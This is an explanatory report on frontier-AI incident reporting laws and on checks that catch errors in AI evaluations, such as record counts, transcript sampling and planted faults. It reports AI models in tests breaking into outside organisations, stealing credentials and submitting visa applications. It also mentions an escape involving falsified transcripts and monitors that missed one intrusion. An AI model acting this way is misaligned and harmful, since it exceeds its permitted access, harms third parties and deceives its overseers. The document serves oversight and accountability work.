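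*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting of AI incidents, with a standard classification and an agency to investigate them. The combination makes sense because each kind of report covers different cases. A company might have to report a serious intrusion, while an employee could volunteer a near miss. But the same event could be reported three times, so the system would also need a reliable way to match reports.

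Aviation's protections would not transfer easily to AI. A pilot may worry about losing a licence, and a regulator can ease that worry by promising not to suspend it. AI researchers have no such licence and may worry more about being fired or revealing trade secrets, which a regulator's promise would not resolve. Anonymity is also harder to preserve because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a description of an unusual test could identify the company and perhaps the team, even without names.

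Some AI incidents are also dangerous to describe in detail. Anthropic removed one case entirely from the public version of its August report for safety reasons, according to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*. Aviation reports can also contain sensitive information, but an account of how a pilot misread an instrument rarely helps anyone cause a crash. A similar reporting system for AI would probably need confidential reports for developers and investigators as well as public ones.

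Aviation's voluntary reports can't measure how often errors occur, because some people report more readily than others. A rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that crews have become more willing to report. The reporting system alone doesn't explain aviation's safety record, since airlines also have strict training, certified equipment and independent accident investigations.

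## Regulatory reporting: from internal records to a filing

Most of what the public knows about incidents at AI developers comes from companies that chose to disclose them, but some reports are now mandatory. California and the European Union already have reporting rules for developers of the most advanced models, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. To comply, someone has to turn logs, chat messages and transcripts into a dated statement that a regulator can use against the company.

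### California, New York and the European Union

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which it calls frontier models. They must report any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or copies them out without permission, and death or injury results.
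- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm. This means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
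- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report can be very short.

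Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also have to file when there has been no incident. Normally every three months, they send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. Smaller developers must report incidents too, but the law's civil penalty applies only to large ones.

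New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Its reporting form has the same four items as California's, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance guidance. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the deadline as 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that late changes brought the law closer to California's and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

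The EU's AI Act covers more models than California's law because it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires the providers of such models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but doesn't specify a number of days. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, does. Companies can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

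| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
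| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Content | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | The same four items | Dates, harm, chain of events, model involved, response and cause, followed by progress reports and a final report |
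| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force? | Yes | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |

### What companies have promised Washington

At the federal level, developers have made a set of promises and face a demand of uncertain legal force. The promises are in the White House Accord, which had no deadlines when AI companies signed it in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists deadlines that six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January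 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement that the controls are meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That kind of access describes the July incidents well. But the commitments are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline and still have no audit result by February. The auditors will also arrive a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first they may have little to audit against.

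Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays an Axios report that a White House task force began requiring AI companies in October to disclose and fix security incidents. Anthropic had told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them.

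The task force called reporting a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Its leaders did warn that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At its first official meeting a few days later, the task force discussed no new laws or rules, though one of its vice chairs is to build a reporting system for developers. Until that system exists, companies have to guess what counts as an incident and how soon they must report it.

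### One event and several clocks

These rules can treat the same event differently, as the intrusions by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 show. Anthropic began its search on Thursday 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. The comparison assumes that Anthropic first knew of them that day.

| Rule | Would the incidents qualify? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not | 8 August |
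| RAISE Act, had it been in force | Probably not, if its definition matches California's | 27 July |
| EU Code, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Possibly | 29 July |
| EU Code, as serious harm to property | Less likely | 8 August |
| White House demand, had it existed | Probably | No number of days announced |

The second kind of incident under SB 53 seems the closest fit, because the models carried out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. However, nobody has reported deaths, injuries, or damage near $1 billion. The fourth kind requires a model to deceive its own developer, and Anthropic's account describes models that used an open connection rather than hiding from the company.

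OpenAI's incident that month comes closer to the fourth kind, since METR found falsified transcripts. But *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to that incident either. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake.

In Europe, the answer depends on whether a few stolen credentials and several hundred rows of data make a breach "serious", and on whether the rules apply. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, which could exclude some or all of these runs. Even if the duty applied, the Commission could not have fined anyone on 24 July, because its power to do so began on 2 August.

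These dates don't show that Anthropic missed a deadline, because the shortest deadline was not yet law and the incidents may not have qualified under the others. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders can't look up whether a company filed one.

The start of the reporting period is as uncertain as the definitions. Under SB 53, it starts with "discovering" the incident. Under the Code, it starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which could be later, because someone may notice an intrusion before connecting it with a model. For New York, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes a period that starts once the developer has determined that an incident occurred, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* uses the word "identifying". Both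 describe the law before its final amendment.

If a company stops its tests on Thursday because something looks wrong and confirms the incident on Friday, it could defend either day as the start of the filing period. The one-day difference hardly matters when the company has 15 days to file, but it is a third of a 72-hour deadline.

The gap is much larger if a company is considered to know about an incident once the evidence reaches its own records. The earliest incidents Anthropic knew of when it published its account dated from April, so a 15-day deadline would have passed by 15 May at the latest, more than two months before anyone looked. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks the question most likely to matter after an incident is "Who knew, and when?" It notes that at both Anthropic and OpenAI, the party that caused the harm held the main evidence and examined it late. OpenAI reportedly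 took about a week after the escape to realise that its own test was responsible.

If the reporting deadline runs from discovery, it never starts for a developer that never searches its logs. Anthropic took on a possible duty to report by searching its records, and a company that had the same incidents but didn't search would have had no such duty. Counting from the day a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the incident would remove the advantage of not searching, although regulators and companies would then argue about what "reasonably careful" means.

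A slow supplier could also cause a developer to miss a reporting deadline. For example, an engineer at a company that builds tests for the developer might notice an open connection on 20 July but not email the developer until 24 July. If the supplier's knowledge counted as the developer's, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 23 July, before the email arrived. The simplest solution seems to be a contract that requires the supplier to report such problems to the developer immediately.

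A notice from one company can also set a reporting deadline for another. Suppose one of the breached organisations was in the EU and its database held personal data. EU data protection law would generally give it 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to tell its regulator. If it first learned of the breach from Anthropic's notice on 27 July, its filing would have been due on 30 July, the day Anthropic's post appeared. The organisation Anthropic had still not reached would have had no deadline yet, because it didn't know about the breach.

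### How errors get into a filing

A filing can only include the incidents that someone has found. A report sent to California in early August would have listed three intrusions, because Anthropic had not yet found the fourth. Under SB 53, a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to, so a first count made in good faith can stay on file after the company knows it is wrong.

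Counts can also differ when nobody has made a mistake. The July account involved three incidents, six test runs, three compromised organisations and 15 outside systems that ran malicious code. All four numbers are correct, and a busy lawyer could enter any of them on a form as the number of incidents. The 20 visa applications could be reported as one incident, two or 20, depending on whether the person filing counts models, months or applications.

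SB 53 contains two definitions of a critical safety incident. Under the reporting provisions, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, while under the whistleblower provisions damage to property is enough. A theft of weights that caused only financial harm would meet the second definition but not the equivalent part of the first, so two teams using different definitions could both count correctly and get different totals.

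A developer also needs an up-to-date **model inventory**, a list of its models and the facts that decide which rules apply to them. SB 53 counts all the computing used to train a model, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Suppose a model's initial training takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations and someone records it as below the 10²⁶ threshold. Reinforcement learning then adds 2 × 10²⁵, which puts the model over the threshold at 1.1 × 10²⁶. If nobody updates the inventory, staff who consult it may conclude that an incident needn't be reported. This seems most likely with internal research models, which have no public release to prompt a check.

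Sign-off also takes time. If someone confirms an incident at 5 p.m. on a Friday, a 72-hour limit expires at 5 p.m. on Monday. If an engineer, a lawyer and an executive then review the draft in turn, each taking one working day, the company will file on Wednesday, two days late. Filing sooner means filing with fewer facts, so a short deadline works best when the form is short and corrections are easy. New York's form is short, but how easy corrections are will depend partly on how the new office treats a company whose second report contradicts its first.

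The last kind of error is a statement that nobody can trace to evidence. Someone writes "no customer data was affected" in a chat, a colleague copies it into the draft, and by the time the executive signs, no one remembers who checked it. Knight Capital's chief executive signed a faulty certificate after eight senior employees had signed a similar document. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company that can't find the basis for a statement will struggle to show that the statement was reasonable.

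A traceable statement can still be false. Anthropic could trace its July claims about what its models believed to the models' own words, but it still had to withdraw some of them. Because readers could see what the claims were based on, they could also see why the claims were weak.

### What banks learned about risk data

Banks have spent more than a decade on a similar problem. During the 2008 financial crisis, many large banks could not quickly add up how much they stood to lose if a borrower or trading partner failed, because the figures sat in separate systems. In January 2013, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, published 14 principles on collecting and reporting risk data, known as BCBS 239. Eleven are for banks and three for their supervisors. The largest banks had until January 2016 to comply.

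Three of the principles cover the data itself. **Accuracy** means that risk figures should be reliable and agree with the bank's other records, including its accounts where appropriate. **Completeness** means capturing all material risks across the whole group, so that the bank doesn't miss a large exposure in a small subsidiary. **Timeliness** means that a bank should be able to produce the figures fast enough for the risk in question, and faster in a crisis.

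The Committee wanted banks to combine their data mostly automatically, to reduce the chance of error, but it didn't ban manual work. Under its principles, a bank that relies on spreadsheets should have effective controls over them, document its manual workarounds, and explain why they are appropriate. JPMorgan's copy-and-paste risk model, in use a year before the principles appeared, would have been hard to defend by that standard.

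BCBS 239 also suggests a sensible test of how accurate a report has to be. An error is material if it could influence readers' decisions. By that test, a small error in an AI model's score matters most when the score is near a danger threshold.

In a progress report of November 2023, almost eight years after the deadline, the Basel Committee found that only two of the 31 large banks that supervisors had assessed fully complied with all the principles. No principle had been met by every bank. Full compliance with 11 demanding principles is a high bar, so the other 29 banks may still have had useful data. But the results show that large, wealthy companies under close supervision can take many years to learn to report their own risks reliably.

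Repairs can take years, even after a penalty. In October 2020, a US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined Citigroup $400 million over long-standing weaknesses in risk management, data governance and internal controls, and ordered it to fix them. In July 2024, the same regulator and the Federal Reserve imposed further fines of about $136 million because the bank had made too little progress, particularly on data quality, despite spending heavily on the repairs.

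AI developers are younger than banks, so they have fewer decades-old systems to connect, and AI models can help them search their records. But a bank can add up its exposures in dollars and compare the total with its accounts. AI developers have no equivalent ledger for incidents, and no common unit for adding up a deleted computing job, a visa application and a stolen password. A developer can at least check whether it has searched every test run it started, which would catch missing transcripts but not a badly judged one.

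### Whether reporting makes anyone safer

A sceptic could say that these duties mainly produce paperwork, and that a company can file every form on time and remain unsafe. SB 53 did not cover the first widely known hack by an AI developer's own models. Its maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company it can apply to, and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. Staff would also have to decide whether an event meets a legal definition, taking time they might have spent testing a network connection.

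A legal duty doesn't ensure compliance. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI released models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This allegation is not a finding by a regulator or court.

A company can't report what it hasn't recorded, so a duty to report gives it a reason to keep better records. SB 53 also covers more than reporting, because a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own published safety framework. An agency that receives reports from several companies can notice connections that no single company could see, such as the supplier that the four developers with misconfigured tests had in common.

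That reply is convincing only if the reports arrive, and under SB 53's definitions, reports on those tests probably wouldn't have arrived. The problem is the threshold rather than reporting itself. A lower threshold with the same short form would catch more warnings, and each report would still take little work, though the agency would need people to read them. Even some of the companies have moved in this direction. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

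Confidentiality also limits the benefit, because other developers can't check their own systems for a fault they never hear about. But companies are probably franker in reports that rivals and journalists can't obtain. California's compromise is an annual summary with the identifying details removed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If it shows no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether nothing happened, nothing met the definition, or nobody checked for incidents.

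## Checks and records that catch errors

A filing that lists no incidents is weak evidence that none occurred unless someone has checked that the records behind it are complete. The easiest first check is to count the records.

### Comparing what went in with what came out

In a reconciliation, the sender notes how many records it sent, the recipient counts how many arrived, and someone explains any difference before anyone uses the data. A daily row count could have exposed England's missing COVID-19 cases almost at once.

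If a program drops one test run and stores another twice, the total is still right, so comparing lists of run numbers is safer than comparing totals. Neither method detects a wrong value in a record that did arrive, so someone also has to compare the contents of the records, or at least a sample of them. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, drew 360 cases at random from their study data and compared them with the hospitals' original records. Names differed in 1.7% of cases, procedure or diagnosis codes in 0.8%, and operation times in 0.3%.

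Counting takes little time, but it requires a separate list of what should exist. When Anthropic searched for intrusions in July 2026, it relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and the agents missed a set. Comparing their selection with a list of every run started would probably have revealed the missing transcripts before August.

In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend something similar. In their worked example, they removed empty and incomplete runs from a set of hacking tests, then checked that every combination of model and evaluation had the same number of samples. They ended up with 1,247 transcripts from four models. That number isn't divisible by four, so the models can't have contributed equally. There may be a harmless reason, such as a model that never attempted some of the tests, but someone should explain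 a difference like this during a reconciliation. It also helps to count runs before and after removing incomplete ones, because a run that crashed may be the one with the problem.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

In a proper second review, another person works from the original inputs without seeing the first person's answer, and the two then compare results. This catches slips and faulty reasoning by either person. It takes roughly as much effort as doing the work again, so many organisations settle for having a colleague read the finished result.

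According to CompAct (2008), an actuaries' newsletter, the person who built a spreadsheet knows enough to find its errors but is too confident to look hard, while a colleague is more suspicious but may not understand the model. The newsletter reports that groups of four detected errors at a rate two-thirds higher, but that pairs brought no significant improvement.

Pairs may do poorly because, like Panko's teams of three, they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose a document contains 100 errors and each reviewer finds 60. If the reviewers' misses are independent, two of them together overlook 40% of 40%, or 16 errors. Now suppose that 20 of the errors follow from an assumption that every reviewer shares, and that each reviewer finds 75% of the other 80. Each still finds 60, but together they overlook 25:

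| Reviewers | Errors missed if reviewers are independent | Errors missed if they share one assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 16 | 25 |
| 3 | 6 | 21 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 |

Adding reviewers never gets the second figure below 20. Anthropic and Irregular were in this position before July because neither knew that the tests had internet access. A second engineer who compared the prompt with the test plan would have found that they agreed. Giving the second reviewer different evidence solves this problem. Someone who tries to load a web page from inside the test can discover that the plan is wrong without having any reason to doubt it.

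The computer scientists Knight and Leveson suspected that people tend to get the same difficult parts of a problem wrong. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, they tested whether people who work separately make independent mistakes. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar reflections show a threat. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million random test cases. Twenty-three versions were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet eight versions failed on the same input in some cases, which would be practically impossible if failures at such low rates were independent.

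AI models that check other models' work have the same weakness. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges choose the better of two answers in more than 1,000 pairs where the right choice was known. They then worked out how many independent judges would provide as much statistical information:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges count as ten independent judges if *ρ* is 0, and as only one if *ρ* is 1. The measured value was about 0.21, which makes ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

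Stronger models were more accurate but less independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together they provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

The evidence is mixed on whether using another company's model avoids shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer had more errors in common. But among the strongest models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated across companies (0.42) as within one (0.40), so a company should not treat agreement among three leading models as three independent confirmations. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of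 the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models alone. A panel therefore needs accurate members as well as independent ones.

### Checklists and their trials

A checklist is a short list of steps that someone confirms at a fixed point, such as just before a test starts. It is meant to catch omissions, like the server that Knight Capital's technician missed. It doesn't catch a step that nobody listed, or one that someone ticks without doing. Filling in the list takes minutes, but training people to use it properly takes longer.

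The best evidence on checklists comes from surgery. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) reported results from eight hospitals in eight countries that introduced a 19-item World Health Organization checklist. The complication rate fell from 11.0% among 3,733 patients before the change to 7.0% among 3,955 patients afterwards, and the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. The study had no comparison group, so other improvements at those hospitals during the same period could account for part of the drop.

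A much larger test followed when Ontario's government began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after the change. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. That range includes a modest benefit but not the near-halving seen in the first study.

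One possible explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without changing what they did. Nearly all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 99% of operations, but these figures were self-reported. At a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, staff fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients with a complete checklist. That comparison probably overstates the checklist's benefit, since staff may be more likely to skip it when a patient is already in danger. Urbach and colleagues also suggest that hospitals in the earlier studies did better because they knew researchers were watching, and that journals publish successes more readily than failures.

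Haugen and colleagues ran a randomised trial to avoid some of these problems. Five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals introduced the checklist one after another, in an order drawn by lot, so researchers could compare each specialty with its own earlier results and with specialties still waiting. In operations where staff used the whole checklist, complications fell by 8.4 percentage points, from 19.9% to 11.5%. The reduction was 7.5 points across all operations after the checklist was introduced, including those where staff skipped some or all of it. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which was not statistically significant. Orthopaedic surgery rose from 33% to 55% of operations during the trial, but the effect on complications remained after the researchers adjusted for the changing mix of operations.

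*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a later review of 25 studies, found mixed results. In one of those studies, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but deaths and infections after six other kinds of surgery did not change significantly. With that many comparisons, one good result could easily be due to chance.

The Norwegian trial has the strongest design, but it covered only two hospitals. Ontario's data cover a whole province that adopted checklists under public pressure, which is closer to what an AI developer would experience if a regulator or customer demanded one. A checklist probably helps when people carry out each step, but requiring one doesn't ensure that they do. Having people record a result instead of ticking a box should make it harder to complete the checklist without doing the checks. For example, to confirm that internet access is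 blocked, they could enter the address they tried to load, the time, and the error message that came back.

For AI tests, the evidence on checklists comes from experts applying them to other people's finished work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* applied its checklist to ten popular benchmarks. In seven, the score did not reliably reflect success, and in seven, a model could pass or fail for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. All ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. This is good evidence that a checklist helps experts find flaws, but it doesn't show that busy staff would make fewer mistakes if they filled one in before every run.

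### How many transcripts to read

Nobody can read every transcript, so reviewers often read a random sample. If a share *p* of all transcripts is faulty and a reviewer reads *n* of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one faulty transcript is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same formula used for the chance of at least one error in a series of steps.

Anthropic first estimated that 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes exposed the model's reasoning to the grader. At that rate, a random sample of 100 episodes would almost certainly include at least one affected episode, because the chance of including none is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%.

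The reviewer must also recognise the fault. Redwood Research makes this condition explicit: an audit of 100 samples would probably have worked if the person doing it knew that keeping the reasoning hidden was a goal. Without that knowledge, a reviewer could look straight at the reasoning in a grader's input and see nothing wrong. If a reviewer recognises a share *s* of the faults they see, *p* in the formula becomes *p* × *s*:

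| Share of transcripts with the fault | Transcripts read | Chance the sample includes one | Chance the reviewer notices one, if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 100 | 99.98% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 6 in 141,006 | 1,000 | 4% | 2% |

A reviewer can miss most instances of a common fault and still notice it. If a fault affects 8% of transcripts, a reviewer who recognises it in only one in ten of the affected transcripts has a 55% chance of noticing it in a sample of 100. Reading more transcripts doesn't help a reviewer who can't recognise the fault at all.

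The formula also gives the number of clean transcripts needed to rule out a common fault. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) wanted to rule out a fault in 5% or more of a benchmark's transcripts. They assumed that people recognise 80% of faults and AI scanners 50%. On those assumptions, about 75 clean transcripts are enough if people read them, or about 120 if a scanner does. When people read 75 transcripts, the chance of missing a fault that common is 0.96^75, or just under 5%.

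Checking a sample of runs by hand is impractical when faults are rare. Anthropic first found six affected runs among 141,006. A reviewer would have to read about 55,000 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one of those six, which would take more than 9,000 hours at ten minutes per run.

Choosing transcripts deliberately instead of at random helps when faults are concentrated in a few exercises or tasks. Four of those six runs came from the same exercise, and the exposed reasoning came from three kinds of training task. Reading one or two transcripts from every exercise can therefore find a fault that a random sample would miss, and the amount of reading depends on the number of exercises rather than the number of runs. Redwood Research suggests giving extra attention to the most influential parts of training, such as the end, where Anthropic's smaller exposure was concentrated.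 Dubois and colleagues recommend looking at runs that ended in errors, runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, and models that failed easy tasks after solving harder ones. Samples chosen this way are good for finding faults but can't show how common they are.

Finding the rarest faults requires a targeted search of all the data. In Anthropic's second search for intrusions, for example, a filter narrowed the transcripts to about 2% for Claude to read.

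A targeted search can find only what someone has described. Dubois and colleagues searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find out whether models were refusing to do parts of a hacking test. They found some refusals but missed others that were just as clear, because the models had phrased them differently. Mohl and colleagues had similar results with AI scanners. The scanners found flaws in five widely used benchmarks, including some that random reading would probably have missed, but they did not find every known case. It makes sense to search for known faults and also read a random sample to find unexpected ones.

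### Altering only the reasoning

Redwood Research proposes a more direct test for the exposure of a model's chain of thought. It works without anyone having to understand the grader's code:

1. Take a random training episode, including the task, the model's reasoning, its actions and its answer.
2. Ask the grader to score it.
3. Change the reasoning and leave everything else as it was.
4. Ask the grader to score it again.

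If the grader can't see the reasoning, the change can't affect the score. If the score moves, something has leaked.

An AI grader may give the same episode slightly different scores each time. Suppose its scores on a ten-point scale vary by about 0.5 (one standard deviation) and seeing the reasoning lowers them by 0.1. In a single pair of scores, one with the reasoning and one without, the random variation would hide the effect. Over 200 pairs, the random error in the average difference shrinks to 0.5 × √(2/200), or 0.05. The effect is twice that size, which is usually enough to distinguish it from chance.

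Running the test separately for each training environment is better than averaging over all of them. If one environment in twelve is faulty, averaging in the other eleven will dilute the difference until it cannot be distinguished from noise.

New text in which the model admits to cheating is more likely to change the score than another dull paragraph, which may have no effect even if the grader reads it. Searching the grader's input for a distinctive phrase from the reasoning would be a useful second check, because it would show that the grader received the reasoning even if the score didn't change.

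Neither check would detect a model that thinks aloud in its answer.

### Planting errors on purpose

When reviewers find no errors, there may be none, or the reviewers may have missed them. Planting known errors helps distinguish these cases. Someone who isn't reviewing inserts, say, 20 errors and later counts how many the reviewers caught.

The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real faults remain. If the reviewers catch 15 of the 20 planted faults (75%) and also report 30 real ones, those 30 are probably about 75% of the real total, which would be about 40, with 10 still undiscovered. The true number remaining is probably higher, because people plant the faults they can imagine, and those are likely easier to spot than the real ones.

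Natural faults were too rare for Mohl and colleagues to develop their scanners on, so they altered tasks and prompts to create faults of each kind. They sensibly left these examples out of the final measurement of how well the scanners worked, since a scanner can do well on artificial faults but badly on real ones.

A past incident is a more realistic test than an invented one. Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the three intrusions it disclosed in July. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two of the three. New monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore learned of a weakness that it might otherwise have discovered during the next incident.

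Planting errors takes preparation, and someone must remove them all afterwards, because any left behind can do damage, as the test data left over from Knight Capital's 2011 drill did. Keeping a list of the planted errors and counting them during removal should prevent this.

### An audit trail for every published number

For a published figure, an audit trail should let a stranger start from the number in a system card and work back to the transcripts. The record behind "30%" would include:

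- the 12 successes and 40 attempts, with the number of each run
- the exact versions of the model, the tasks and the grading program
- the tools, token limit and network settings
- every run that someone excluded or repeated, with the reason
- the names of the people who ran the test, checked it and approved the figure

With such a record, anyone can repeat the calculation and catch a miscopied or outdated figure. They can also settle questions that would otherwise depend on memory, such as when someone added the faulty formula to JPMorgan's spreadsheet or whether Reinhart and Rogoff meant to exclude certain years. Even with a thorough record, the number can still be wrong if the test was badly designed.

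Complete logs also let people answer questions that only come up later. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents carry out harmful requests. Researchers discovered only later that its error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed that the model was being tested. If the logs had kept only the scores, the researchers might never have found this.

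Keeping an audit trail mainly requires storage and the discipline to record work as it happens. A trail that people fill in from memory at the end of a project is much less reliable. Detailed logs can also contain personal data or dangerous technical information, so a company has to limit who can read them.

### One result, from configuration to system card

Some researchers already separate the jobs in an evaluation. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), AI agents try to improve on published scientific results. They start from a human-verified version of the original result and can't see the data used for the final score. A different agent calculates that score with standard code, and another checks every transcript for cheating. The researchers compared this last agent's verdicts with human judgement. Early trial runs had shown which shortcuts the agents would take.

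The same idea can also apply to a safety evaluation. Suppose the team with 40 hacking tasks gives its model five attempts at each, for 200 runs in all. This design is an illustration, and no trial of the whole sequence seems to have been published.

| Stage | Who checks | What they check | What stops the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | An engineer from another team, who signs the result | Model version, tools and token limit, read from the running system; whether a web page loads from inside the test | Any difference from the written specification, or a missing signature |
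| Solvability | The author of the tasks | Whether a known solution passes every task, and whether an agent that does nothing fails | A known solution that fails, or an idle agent that passes |
| Running | An operator on duty | Alerts from a monitor that knows the permitted targets | Any action outside those targets |
| Counting | A data engineer | Run numbers started against transcripts stored | A missing or duplicated transcript |
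| Review | Two security experts who don't know the score | 75 random transcripts, every unusually short success, and five planted faults | An unexplained fault, or more than one planted fault missed |
| Publication | Someone who did not write the system card | The figure and its conditions, recalculated from the run records | Any mismatch |

The configuration check doesn't detect that six of the 40 servers are offline, but the known solutions fail on those six tasks, so the author repairs the servers before the model starts. After the run, the engineer counts 197 transcripts instead of 200 because three runs crashed. The team decided beforehand to repeat crashed runs and keep the failed records, so nobody has to choose how to handle them while looking at the results.

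The grading program counts 70 successes in 200 runs, or 35%. One reviewer notices that the model found an answer in a leftover file. A search of all 200 transcripts for the file's name shows that the same thing happened in six successful runs, all on two tasks. The team deletes the file and repeats all ten runs of those tasks. Counting the six as failures would be quicker, but it could understate what the model can do, which is the more dangerous mistake in this kind of test. The model succeeds in two of the repeated runs, so the total is now 64 + 2, or 66 of 200. The system card reports 33%, with a note that the team repeated ten runs because of a leaked answer and three because of crashes.

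Reading 75 transcripts takes more than 12 hours at ten minutes each, and a transcript of a long hacking attempt could take much longer than that. A tester with only 48 hours to deliver results would be tempted to skip this stage, so the people who can stop the process should not be the ones responsible for the deadline. If an executive decides to go ahead anyway, the design requires a written reason, which stays with the figure and appears in the system card.

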